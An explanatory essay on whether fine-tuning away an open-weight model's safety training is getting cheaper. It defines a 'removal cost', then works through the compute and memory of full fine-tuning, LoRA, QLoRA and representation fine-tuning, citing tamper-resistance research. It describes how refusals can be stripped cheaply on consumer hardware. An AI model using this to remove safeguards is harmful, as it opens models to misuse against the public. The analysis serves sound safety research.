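# Is it getting cheaper to fine-tune away a model's safety training?

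## Safety training, fine-tuning and the meaning of cost

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define the calculation behind each prediction. Small models have a few billion weights and the largest have trillions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

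Developers set a model's weights by training it in stages. During pretraining, the model makes predictions over trillions of fragments of text (tokens), and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime, so developers add safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. They adjust the same weights by training the model on further examples or rewarding the responses they want.

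Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it learns their style. The problem arises because safety training is mostly fine-tuning too, so the same kind of training that puts refusals into the weights can remove them if it uses different examples.

### Why a safeguard in the weights comes off

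An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation. The framework also calls release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one when copies are already on other people's machines.

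A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and monitor for abuse. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these protections, and can also change the safety behavior the developer trained into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. However, some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override guardrails that way too.

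*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that may explain why removing safety training takes less work than the original training did. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", and a little further fine-tuning on a relevant task brings the hidden capability back. If refusals work like this, a model that declines to answer a chemistry question still has the capability to answer it, and removing the refusal only requires undoing the wrapper. The finding is about fine-tuning in general, though, and a developer might manage to build safeguards that go deeper. Even so, Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical defence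 can at best make the job onerous.

The thing to measure is therefore how onerous it is to remove a safeguard. If money is the only barrier, the safeguard works only while removing it costs more than a misuser would pay. If that cost falls every year, a model that was safe enough when it was released can later become unsafe, and nobody can recall the weights.

In a 1975 paper on computer security, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this kind of reasoning as the "work factor", which means comparing the cost of circumventing a protection with the resources of a potential attacker (pages reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). They thought the idea applied only imperfectly to computers, because attackers often get in by waiting for a hardware failure or finding a programming error, and it is very hard to estimate how long that takes. The idea fits fine-tuning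 better, because fine-tuning is a systematic procedure that an experimenter can run while counting the resources it uses.

### A definition of removal cost

The removal cost of a model is the least amount of resources that brings its refusals of harmful requests below a stated level while keeping a stated share of its ability. In symbols:

C(M) = the smallest c(a) for which r(a(M)) ≤ ρ and g(a(M)) ≥ κ · g(M)

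M is the model, a is a procedure for altering it, and a(M) is the altered model. The function r gives the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses, and ρ is the level to which that share has to fall. The function g gives a model's score on an ability test, κ is the fraction of M's score that a(M) has to keep, and c(a) is whatever the procedure uses up.

Removal cost draws on earlier work on defences. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed training models so that adapting them to a harmful task would take more data, compute and talent. It described two measures of this difficulty, the adapted model's performance with a fixed amount of data and the compute needed to reach a fixed performance. Removal cost is the second kind. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) added a threshold of acceptable harmfulness, set by the defender,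 and a budget that limits the attacker's training steps. Under "strong resistance" the model never crosses the threshold, however long the training. Under "weak resistance" it does, but only after more steps than the budget allows. Removal cost is finite only under weak resistance, which is the only kind possible if Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes anything.

The cost is defined as the smallest over all procedures, so nobody observes it directly. A published figure is what one successful attempt cost, which makes it an upper bound. A lower figure a year later may mean that methods improved, or just that the second experimenter was more frugal.

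Two such figures are comparable only if four things match.

The cost of fine-tuning away safety training depends partly on the model. The amount of computation in a training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a test on a model with 70 billion parameters will cost about ten times as much as the same test on one with 7 billion. Models of the same size can also differ in how much safety training they received.

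Definitions of removal also differ in how far refusals must fall. Cutting refusals from 95% to 50% is a different job from cutting them to 5%, but an author could describe either as removal. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives two possible thresholds for when a defence has failed. Under the stricter one, it fails once the model becomes more harmful than the original safety-trained model was before the attack. Under the looser one, it holds as long as the attacked model is less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack. The same training run could therefore defeat a defence under the stricter threshold but not under the looser one, which the paper recommends only as an early research goal, not as a real defence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, defines a similar quantity for dangerous biological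 knowledge, called "circumvention cost", and its author concedes that safeguards have no clear breaking point.

Ability has to be held fixed because careless training can damage a model so badly that it refuses nothing and knows very little, which counts as a success on a test that only measures refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. They allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that scored 60 beforehand has to score at least 54 afterwards. In the notation above, κ is 0.9. They say this may not be a requirement for every real attack, but they include it so that a high harmfulness score reflects some capacity to help with harm.

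What people count varies most of all:

| Unit | What it records | What can change it without a better method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP (one floating-point operation) | The arithmetic of training | A larger or smaller model |
| Memory | How much data the hardware must hold at once, and so which machines will do | Storing the weights in fewer bits |
| GPU-hours (one graphics processor in use for one hour) | Time on the hardware | A faster chip |
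| Dollars | The bill | Rental prices |
| Labour | Skilled people's time | Who is doing the work |

Henderson and colleagues also list training steps, clock time and the number of settings tried. The number of settings matters because if an experimenter makes thirty attempts and reports only the price of the one that worked, the figure is the cost of removal for somebody who already knows the right settings. Casper and colleagues say tests of tampering are hard to compare partly because they use different measures (tokens, steps, compute, effort). They point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands them may be weaker than it sounds.

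A method can also lower one row of the table and barely change another. Low-rank adapters, which train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, reduce memory use a great deal but arithmetic much less. Whether a method is "cheaper" can therefore depend on the unit being measured.

### Three reasons a price can fall

Suppose two dollar figures do match on refusals and ability, and the later one is lower. There are three quite different explanations, and a rough formula for the computing bill keeps them apart:

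dollars ≈ (number of parameters × arithmetic per parameter) ÷ arithmetic per dollar

Better methods reduce the arithmetic per parameter, for instance by needing fewer examples to get the same result. Cheaper hardware lets a dollar buy more arithmetic. A developer may also release a smaller model that is as capable as an older, larger one, which reduces the number of parameters.

Saltzer and Schroeder's example of the work factor isolates the effect of faster hardware. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need more than three weeks without a break to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. The computer makes the same number of guesses by the same method, so its speed alone removes the protection.

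Only better methods count as algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the computation needed for the same result. Smaller models of equal ability are slightly harder to classify, because they often come from algorithmic progress in pretraining, which fits the same ability into fewer weights. Removing their refusals then takes less computation even though the removal method hasn't improved.

Growth rates borrowed from elsewhere don't all carry over to the cost of removing safety training. The post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses two estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance about 3 times a year. Multiplied together, they imply that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. The post includes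 many caveats, among them that algorithmic progress tends to come in jumps. Another problem is that the factor of 3 describes reaching a level of performance, which is mostly a matter of building models, and the compute needed to remove refusals has no obvious reason to fall at the same rate. The factor of 1.4 carries over better, since the same chips do both jobs.

### One model, or the best model of the day

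"Is removal getting cheaper?" can still mean two things. Fixed-model cost is the removal cost for one given model over time. Frontier cost is the removal cost for the most capable open-weight model available at each date. These two costs can move in opposite directions.

Suppose that in year 1 the best open model is A, which has 10 billion parameters, and removing its refusals costs $100. Over the next two years, better methods halve the arithmetic needed per parameter, and the price of arithmetic also halves. By year 3, developers have also released B, which is much more capable than A and has 400 billion parameters, and C, which is as capable as A but has 5 billion. The levels of refusal and retained ability stay the same throughout.

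| Model | Parameters | Removal cost, year 1 | Removal cost, year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, best open model in year 1 | 10 billion | $100 | $25 |
| B, best open model in year 3 | 400 billion | not yet released | $1,000 |
| C, as able as A | 5 billion | not yet released | $12.50 |

The fixed-model cost of A fell to a quarter. The frontier cost rose from $100 to $1,000, because the best model grew forty times larger while the price per parameter fell only by a factor of four. It would therefore be correct to report either that removal became four times cheaper or that it became ten times more expensive. C affects neither figure, but it matters to a misuser who needs only A's level of ability and can now get it for an eighth of the original price.

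Measured in FLOP, the fixed-model cost is the least computation that anyone knows how to use on a given model. It can fall or stay level but not rise, because a published method stays published. In dollars, it can rise if renting processors becomes more expensive. For a fixed model, it is therefore more interesting to ask how fast the FLOP cost is falling, and whether it has stopped, than whether it is falling at all. Frontier cost can rise or fall in either unit because it depends on how large a model developers choose to release next, as well as on changes in methods and hardware.

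A developer who wants to know how long the safeguards on a released model will hold needs the fixed-model cost. The frontier cost bears on who can get at the strongest abilities now. Tse and colleagues see a higher barrier there, because serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download. Once one team has paid the frontier cost, everyone else needs only the download and a machine, owned or rented, that can run the model.

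## How low-rank adapters save memory and how little arithmetic they save

Ordinary fine-tuning, also called full fine-tuning, changes every weight in a model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft proposed training a small add-on instead. They built on earlier evidence that a large model can learn a new task even when training can move its weights in only a few directions. They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights is much simpler than the weights themselves, and designed an adapter that can make only simple changes. This low-rank adapter, or LoRA, has become the leading form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

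Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A layer of the model takes in a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W₀ to get its output. Full fine-tuning adjusts the entries of W₀ directly. LoRA leaves them alone and adds a second matrix, the product of two thin ones:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever sets up the training chooses r, the rank. At rank 1, B is one column and A is one row, and each entry of BA is one number from B multiplied by one number from A. BA has as many entries as W₀, but only d + k numbers determine them. At rank 16, BA is the sum of sixteen such matrices. Most possible changes to W₀ don't have this form, so LoRA works only if some useful change can be closely approximated this way.

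A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B. Afterwards one can either replace W₀ with W₀ + BA, which gives a model that runs as fast as the original, or keep the adapter as a separate file. One of Hu and colleagues' adapters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

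A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 8,192 × 16 numbers in each of B and A, which makes 262,144 trained parameters, or 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues report a 10,000-fold reduction for GPT-3. The cost of training falls by much less than either ratio.

### The arithmetic falls by a third

Let N be the number of parameters in a model. To train it on one token, the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction. This takes about 2N FLOP, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards from the error in the prediction. At each layer, it passes the error signal to the layer below and calculates how each weight should change (the gradient). Each of these two steps takes about 2N FLOP over the whole model, so full fine-tuning requires about 6N FLOP per token.

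LoRA avoids only the last of these costs. Frozen weights need no gradients, but the model can't make a prediction without them, and the error signal has to travel back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. With N_LoRA for the number of adapter parameters, the bill is

4N + 6N_LoRA

per token. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, count LoRA's compute with this formula. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, gets the same ratio by listing the matrix multiplications in a single layer. Full fine-tuning needs three large ones, and LoRA needs two large ones plus several small ones.

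At low ranks, the adapter itself adds little arithmetic. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, has 0.70 billion parameters. A rank-16 adapter has a sixteenth of that, about 44 million. Its term in the formula adds 0.26 billion FLOP per token to the 32 billion for the frozen weights, compared with 48 billion for full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore takes 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 75% at rank 256.

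Shrinking the rank-16 adapter further, even to nothing, would reduce the arithmetic by less than 1%, because nearly all of it already comes from the frozen weights. The same limit applies to any method that trains even fewer parameters, such as representation fine-tuning, as long as the error signal still has to pass through the whole model.

Stopping the error signal partway saves more. Ko tried this on LLaMA2-7B with an alternative to LoRA that trains selected columns of the existing matrices. Training only the upper three-quarters of the layers took 13% less time than training all of them and gave the same score, 52.0, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Training only the upper half took 29% less time, but the score dropped to 47.1, not far above the 45.9 the model scored without fine-tuning. Even eliminating the backward pass entirely would leave the forward pass, which is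 a third of the original arithmetic.

Suppose a company wants an 8-billion-parameter model to answer customer-support questions in its house style, and has 10 million tokens of old support conversations to train on.

Full fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

LoRA: 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The second line omits the adapter term, which is small. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training programs typically reach only part of that peak. At 40% of it, the full fine-tune takes about 64 minutes of processor time and the LoRA version about 43. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, LoRA saves the company about 70 cents.

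Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA reduces the arithmetic by up to a third, but only once. A steady yearly fall in the FLOPs needed to fine-tune a fixed model would therefore require some other cause, such as methods that get the same result from fewer tokens.

### Whether LoRA needs more training for the same result

The formula gives the arithmetic per token, so the total also depends on how many tokens the training takes. If LoRA needs 1.5 times as many tokens as full fine-tuning to reach the same result, it saves no arithmetic, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1.

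Early results suggested that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million adapter parameters for the small model RoBERTa-base and averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later comparisons that were less favorable. Ding and colleagues (2023) covered more than 100 tasks and found LoRA 1.96 points behind on average. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that earlier reports of parity had used the same data to pick the best version of a model and to report its score. When they used separate data and repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

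Thinking Machines Lab tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning examples, using both full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for every setup. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved by nearly the same amount at each training step. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and they did so sooner at lower ranks. The researchers think this happens because the adapter runs out of capacity to store the information in the data. They found that LoRA had enough capacity for datasets of the size people usually fine-tune on.

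In reinforcement learning, where the training program rewards a model for correct answers, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this, because a reward carries very little information. If each attempt at a problem yields one bit (right or wrong), then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

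LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the adapter, and sometimes when the training program processed many examples before each adjustment. Raising the rank didn't fix the second problem. LoRA also did worse when the researchers followed Hu and colleagues in attaching adapters only to the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. The supervised tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how good their answers were. The company chose prediction error because it is less noisy, but equal prediction error doesn't guarantee equally useful answers.

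Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and publishes training software, repeated part of this work with a 3-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the average reward followed the same curve with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and LoRA used much less memory. The company's guide, named *LoRA Without Regret* after the original, gives LoRA's compute as about 67% of full fine-tuning's. That is the ratio of 4N to 6N, so it holds when both methods take the same number of steps.

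Low-rank adapters may not match full fine-tuning on harder material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both settings, while rank 256 closed the gap for the instruction examples but not for continued pretraining. This fits the capacity explanation reasonably well, since 20 billion tokens is two thousand times as much text as in the customer-support example.

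Huang and colleagues fixed a result and recorded how much compute each method used to reach it, which is also how removal cost is measured. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on artificial logic puzzles that get harder in stages by requiring the model to search more steps ahead. To reach 128 search steps, LoRA used 0.95 times the compute of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 0.85 times at rank 64. It needed 1.56 times as many training steps at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64, so the extra training used up most of the one-third saving in compute per step.

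The ratio also depended heavily on where training stopped. At the earlier milestone of 32 steps, the rank-8 adapter had used 1.9 times the compute of full fine-tuning, and the rank-64 adapter had also used slightly more. The rank-8 adapter caught up only later, partly because most of its extra steps fell in the early stages, where the puzzles are shorter and each step takes less compute. On a short run, a small adapter can therefore use more arithmetic than full fine-tuning.

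These ratios are rough because Huang and colleagues ran each method only once. The outcome of a training run varies with its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting values in A. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation study in which comparing methods using one run each produced a false improvement about one time in ten and failed to detect three out of four real improvements.

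Their own experiment is much better controlled, though its models have only 400 million parameters. They trained models to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 seeds per condition. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. For one of their two model types, they then searched for the best learning rate in the same way for both methods, and the difference fell within a margin they had set beforehand as too small to matter. So much of the published disagreement about LoRA may come from how carefully each team tuned each method.

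The evidence supports parity with full fine-tuning for small, narrow jobs that use a well-chosen adapter, but not for large datasets or difficult new skills. The customer-support job falls in the first group. But all of these experiments teach a model something, and we can't tell from them whether the same ratios apply when the training undoes a behaviour such as refusing.

LoRA also saves less time than its reduction in arithmetic suggests. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, each processor handled 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. The time per token fell by 25%, less than the 33% that the formula predicts. On three small models, of 0.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, Ko found that the forward and backward passes together took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA on an A100. Ko attributes the slowdown to the adapters, which add a series of small multiplications that the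 processor has to do in sequence, whereas it does one large multiplication very efficiently.

Ko's timings leave out the final update of the weights, which takes more work in full fine-tuning. He was also arguing for a rival method, and he accepts that LoRA can be faster when a model is large enough. The slowdown he measured at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore compatible with the speed-up Hu and colleagues reported at 175 billion, but neither result shows where between those sizes LoRA starts to save time.

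### The memory falls much further

Training needs far more memory than running a model, because the computer has to keep several numbers for every weight it trains. Most people train with Adam, which uses gradients to adjust the weights and keeps two running averages for each one. In a common setup, each weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit value the model computes with, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy, and 8 for the two averages.

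A frozen weight needs only the first 2 bytes, or half a byte if the computer stores it in 4 bits. For the customer-support model, with a rank-16 adapter, the sums are:

| Held in memory, 8 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit frozen weights | LoRA, 4-bit frozen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Their gradients | 16 GB | none | none |
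| Their 32-bit copies | 32 GB | none | none |
| Adam's running averages | 64 GB | none | none |
| The adapter, with all of the above | none | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | about 17 GB | about 5 GB |

The totals depend on the setup. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the customer-support model would need 96 GB. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory needed for GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, or from about 7 bytes per parameter to 2. With either starting figure, LoRA removes most of the memory use, and the frozen model accounts for most of what remains.

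The table leaves out the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results that the computer stores during the forward pass through the network and uses during the backward pass. This memory grows with the length and number of examples processed at once. Sebastian Raschka, a writer of machine-learning textbooks, points out that LoRA doesn't remove the need for it, because the error signal still has to pass back through the network.

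Most fine-tuning programs can save activation memory through gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. Dettmers and colleagues report that, in a 7-billion-parameter model, this cuts one part of the memory from 567 megabytes to about 18 per training example. This requires roughly one extra forward pass. Full fine-tuning then takes about 8N FLOP per token and LoRA about 6N, so LoRA's saving in arithmetic shrinks from a third to a quarter.

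### Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

With LoRA, the frozen model is the largest item left in memory, and quantization shrinks it by storing each weight in fewer bits. Researchers had already run quantized models successfully, but Dettmers and colleagues say the existing techniques failed during training. Their method, QLoRA, stores the frozen weights in 4 bits and trains a 16-bit adapter on top.

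Four bits can represent only 16 values, so QLoRA has to round every weight to one of 16 levels. It first splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest in its block. If the largest is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375. The program stores the nearest level, say 0.34, and when it later multiplies by 0.08 it gets about 0.027 instead of 0.03. Because each block is scaled separately, an unusually large weight reduces precision only within its own block.

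Dettmers and colleagues also spaced the 16 levels so that each is used about equally often, in a format they call 4-bit NormalFloat. The weights of a pretrained model usually follow a bell curve around zero, so if the levels were evenly spaced, several would represent values that hardly ever occur.

Each block also needs a 32-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to 0.127 bits by quantizing the scaling factors too, which saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion parameters. Their method also moves some of the data that Adam needs into the computer's ordinary memory when the processor is about to run out of its own. Real 4-bit models still take up more than half a byte per parameter. Their 65-billion-parameter model occupied 41 GB rather than 32.5 GB, so the 4 GB in the table is a minimum.

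None of this saves arithmetic. Each time the program uses a 4-bit weight, it converts the weight back to 16 bits and multiplies in 16 bits. QLoRA therefore needs the same 4N + 6N_LoRA FLOP as LoRA, plus the conversion.

Training the adapter appears to make up for most of the damage done by rounding 65 billion numbers to 16 levels. On LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, QLoRA averaged 53.1% on MMLU and LoRA with 16-bit weights averaged 53.0%. With a more conventional 4-bit format, the average was 52.2%. These tests didn't include full fine-tuning, which would have needed more than one server for the larger models. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with their own full fine-tuning runs only up to 3 billion parameters, where it performed about as well. For an 11-billion-parameter model, they quote a full fine-tuning score of 62.0 from earlier work, and QLoRA reached 60.9. So the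 evidence that 4-bit storage is harmless is stronger than the evidence that QLoRA equals full fine-tuning at large sizes.

### What the memory saving does to the price

An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning of the customer-support model needs 128 GB before counting activations, so the 64-minute job doesn't fit on one A100, and the company has to split it between at least two. In principle, two processors for 32 minutes cost the same as one for 64, but they have to exchange data constantly, which takes time, and someone has to set up the split.

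LoRA needs about 17 GB, which fits on one A100, or on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB if the activations stay small. With 4-bit weights, the job fits on many gaming cards. Consumer cards are slower than an A100, so the job may take more GPU-hours, but each hour is cheaper, and someone who already owns the card pays only for electricity. LoRA can therefore reduce the price by much more than a third, even though it reduces the arithmetic by a third at most.

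Dettmers and colleagues showed the effect at a larger scale. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter chatbot on a single 48 GB processor in 24 hours, and a 33-billion-parameter one on a 24 GB consumer card in under 12 hours. Full fine-tuning of the larger model would have needed 780 GB of memory, which means ten 80 GB processors just to hold the numbers. For any fixed model, this is a lasting reduction in the hardware needed for fine-tuning, though again it is mostly a one-time reduction. Going from 16 bytes per parameter to half a byte cuts memory by a factor of 32. A second cut of that size is impossible because each weight would have to fit in an eighth of a bit.

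Leading models have since grown enough to offset much of that memory saving. Thinking Machines Lab says they now have upwards of a trillion parameters. An open-weight model of that size takes at least 500 GB in 4-bit form, not far below the 780 GB that full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model took in 2023. Holding the frozen weights alone would take seven 80 GB processors.

Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Thinking Machines Lab tested, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic in training depends on the 3 billion, but all 30 billion have to fit in memory. Memory is therefore an even larger part of the obstacle for these models than for the customer-support model.

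It is also an obstacle to using the model. Thinking Machines Lab points out that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Before LoRA, a developer could release a model that many people had the hardware to run but far fewer could retrain. With LoRA, anyone who can run an open-weight model on their own machine has nearly enough memory to fine-tune it.

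## Representation fine-tuning and adapters with very few parameters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) for a model with 8 billion parameters can contain tens of millions of trained parameters. Researchers have since found ways to adapt models by training far fewer, but a method that trains 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA still requires almost as much computation.

*ReFT* (Wu et al., 2024) proposed representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, as a replacement for LoRA that trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. Some studies of removing safety training have used ReFT.

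### How ReFT edits a model

A model represents each token it processes as a list of numbers, called an activation or hidden representation, which each layer updates. LoRA changes the weights that compute these updates, while ReFT leaves all the weights unchanged and edits some of the lists as they pass through the model.

The main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

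The activation h has d numbers. R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is small, and each row is a direction in the space of possible activations. The product Rh gives the position of h along each of those r directions. W is another matrix of the same shape (not the weight matrix in LoRA's formula), b is a list of r numbers, and Wh + b gives the positions that h should have instead. The bracket is the difference between the two sets of positions, and Rᵀ converts it back into d numbers so that the model can add it to h.

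Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, 5, 1), and R has the single row (1, 0, 0). Then Rh is 2. If Wh + b is 6, then Wh + b − Rh is 4, and the edit adds 4 to the first number only, giving (6, 5, 1). In general, the rows of R are perpendicular and of length one, so the edit sets the r coordinates along those rows and leaves the rest unchanged.

The formula comes from research on how models store information. Researchers test whether a model encodes a concept along certain directions by copying the values along those directions from the model's run on one input into its run on another and seeing how the output changes. Wu and colleagues replaced the copied values with learned ones.

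LoReFT edits only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, in some or all layers. The edits also affect later layers and later tokens, which the model computes from the edited activations. Training adjusts R, W and b, a total of 2rd + r numbers for each edited layer if all its edited positions share them. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,544 numbers per layer, or 2.1 million across the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, which matches the 0.031% of the model's parameters that Wu and colleagues report. The LoRA adapter in their comparison has 0.826%, or about 56 million.

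### ReFT's results on ordinary tasks

Wu and colleagues compared LoReFT with LoRA on four kinds of task. The scores are percentages, and the last column shows how many times more parameters LoRA trained.

| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT | Ratio of trained parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense questions | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 27 |
| Commonsense questions | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 27 |
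| Arithmetic word problems | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic word problems | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 27 |
| Following instructions | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 32 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 | 16 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 16 |

The ratio of 65 comes from a version of LoReFT with half the rank, which scored 84.1 on instruction following and still beat LoRA.

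LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because edits to the prompt lose influence as the answer gets longer, and because the problems are harder. So the claim of equal performance with far fewer parameters holds for only some tasks.

The comparison between LoReFT and LoRA has two weaknesses. Wu and colleagues took the LoRA scores from earlier papers, so different teams tuned the two methods. LoReFT also went through the commonsense training data six times, twice as often as the published LoRA runs. When Wu and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-7B experiment with three passes, LoReFT scored 79.5, still well above LoRA's 74.7. Training for six passes instead of three added 0.7 points and took about twice the computation.

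They also trained LoReFT to follow instructions on only 1,000 examples, a sixty-fourth of the data, and it scored 81.9, slightly above LoRA trained on all the data. They report that training a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 1,000 examples takes 18 minutes on one A100, which would cost about 60 cents at $2 an hour. If ReFT needs 64 times less data than LoRA, it would save a lot of computation. But the comparison doesn't include LoRA trained on the same 1,000 examples, so the task may need few examples whatever the method.

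### Why fewer trained parameters save so little

The model has to run in full for every training token, however small the adapter. Here are the sums for a model with 7 billion parameters, using the FLOP formula and the 16 bytes per trained parameter from the discussion of LoRA:

| Method | Trained parameters | FLOP per token | Memory before activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 42 billion | 112 GB |
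| LoRA | 56 million | 28.3 billion | 14.9 GB |
| LoReFT | 2.1 million | 28.0 billion | 14.0 GB |
| An imaginary adapter with one parameter | 1 | 28.0 billion | 14.0 GB |

Switching from LoRA to LoReFT cuts the number of trained parameters by a factor of 27, but it cuts arithmetic by only about 1% and memory by about 6%. The arithmetic estimate for LoReFT is too high because it includes edits to every token, when LoReFT edits only a few.

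A method that edits only the upper layers can save a bit more by stopping backpropagation before it reaches the lower layers, as Ko did, but LoRA gets the same saving if the lower layers have no adapters.

DiReFT, Wu and colleagues' simplified version of LoReFT, also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to cost. It drops the requirement that the rows of R be perpendicular and doesn't subtract Rh. On LLaMA-7B it trains as many parameters as LoReFT, equal to 0.031% of the model's total, but they designed it to train faster. It scored 79.0 on the commonsense questions, compared with 80.2 for LoReFT.

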